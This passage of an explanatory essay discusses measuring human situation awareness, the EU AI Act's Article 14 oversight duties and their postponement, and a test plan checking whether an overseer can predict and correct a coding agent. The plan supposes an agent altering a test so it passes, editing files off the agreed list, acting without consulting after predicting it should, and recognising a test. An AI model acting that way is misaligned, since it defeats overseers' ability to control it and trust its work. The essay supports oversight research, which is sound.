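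Raja Parasuraman, Thomas Sheridan and Christopher Wickens replied in 2008 that a large body of experimental evidence supports the concepts of situation awareness, mental workload and trust. Researchers can measure situation awareness separately from performance, since an operator may understand a situation and still choose badly, or do well by luck. The measures predict performance and indicate different remedies, such as fewer tasks for an overloaded operator or a better display for one who has lost track of which mode the system is in.

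The two sides are partly discussing different uses of the same words. Dekker and Hollnagel's objection is persuasive against diagnoses that rest only on the accident itself, as some accounts of automation surprises do. It is much weaker against a score that a researcher records beforehand and that could fail to predict anything. Researchers testing for incompatible representations should therefore state the expected mismatch in advance, such as a false belief about which files an agent can open. The test should also predict failures better than past performance alone does. Kowalyshyn and Scheutz have not yet shown that counts of discrepancies do this.

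### What EU law requires

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, overseers must be able to "properly understand the relevant capacities and limitations" of the system, notice when it behaves unexpectedly, interpret its output correctly, and remain aware of the temptation to rely on it too much. They must also be able to disregard its output or stop it. The Act lists recruitment as a high-risk use, so the hiring software would be covered, but most coding agents probably would not.

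These duties were due to apply from August 2026. An amendment that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as recruitment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety rules. The National Law Review reports the new dates in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

Article 14 doesn't specify how to test an overseer's understanding or what score would be enough. The Act leaves technical detail to European standards, and delays in writing them were one of the European Commission's main reasons for proposing the postponement. The medical device standard IEC 62366-1 comes closer, because it requires manufacturers to check that representative users can carry out safety-critical tasks. But it covers safe use in general and doesn't include a measure of how well someone understands an AI system. Article 14 also covers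 only the overseer's understanding of the system, not the system's representation of the overseer.

### A test plan for the overseer of a coding agent

Suppose a company wants to test the overseer of an agent that edits code several teams share. A tester builds 40 scenarios in a copy of the code base, concentrating on points where the overseer or the agent relies on the other. The scenarios cover whether the agent can open files listed in .gitignore, whether it will change a test to make it pass, and whether it will still follow a rule the overseer gave it last week. In ten scenarios, the overseer corrects the agent halfway through, for example by telling it to leave the billing code alone, and has to predict what it will do next.

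About half of the scenarios should involve behaviour that a careful engineer wouldn't expect, following Poché and colleagues' advice to include extra errors. Some should be copies of real past tasks, because Mayne and colleagues occasionally saw signs that a model had recognised a test. The tester runs the agent 30 times on each scenario. If the agent does the same thing in at least 80 per cent of runs, that behaviour is the right answer. Otherwise, the right answer is "it varies".

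| What the test covers | What happens | Where the right answer comes from |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Whether she can predict the agent | She predicts what it will do in each scenario, first without seeing its plan and then with it. | The repeated runs |
| Whether the agent can predict her | For 40 other requests, it predicts whether she would approve, refuse or want it to ask first. | Her own decisions, which she makes without seeing its predictions |
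| What she notices | Three times in a working session, the tester hides her screen and asks what the agent is doing, whether it is waiting for her and what it will do next. | The agent's log |
| Whether she can correct it | Without warning, the tester makes the agent edit a file that isn't on the agreed list. | The log, which shows how soon she stopped it and whether stopping it had the effect she predicted |

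Suppose she predicts 32 of the 40 scenarios correctly without the plan, and a colleague who has never used the agent predicts 24. She has closed half the gap between the colleague's score and a perfect one, which is a fair measure of what she knows about this agent beyond common sense. The total is imprecise, because with 40 scenarios a score of 80 per cent is compatible with a true rate of about 65 to 90 per cent. A high total can also include a dangerous mistake, such as believing that the agent can't read a file of passwords, so the company should decide beforehand which errors mean failure whatever the total. If seeing the plan makes her more confident but no more accurate, the plan in its present form is harmful.

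The agent's overall score can also mislead. If the overseer would approve 30 of the 40 requests, an agent that always predicted approval would be right 75 per cent of the time and miss every refusal. The tester should report accuracy on the refusals separately, and also let the agent work on those requests to see whether it stops to ask, because an agent may predict that she would want to be consulted and then go ahead without her.

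After each model update, the tester runs the new version on the old scenarios before the overseer starts using it. This takes 1,200 runs but none of her time. Suppose the agent's behaviour has changed in six scenarios. She had predicted the old behaviour correctly in five of them, and in the sixth the agent now does what she had wrongly expected. Her old predictions are now right in 28 scenarios instead of 32, so her score has fallen from 80 to 70 per cent although she has forgotten nothing. The tester tells her what has changed and then tests her on new scenarios of the same kind, since she might simply remember the answers to the old ones. The agent must also repeat its half of the test, because the new version may interpret her instructions differently. If the update has made her wrong about something irreversible, the company should keep the old version, or block that action, until she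 passes.
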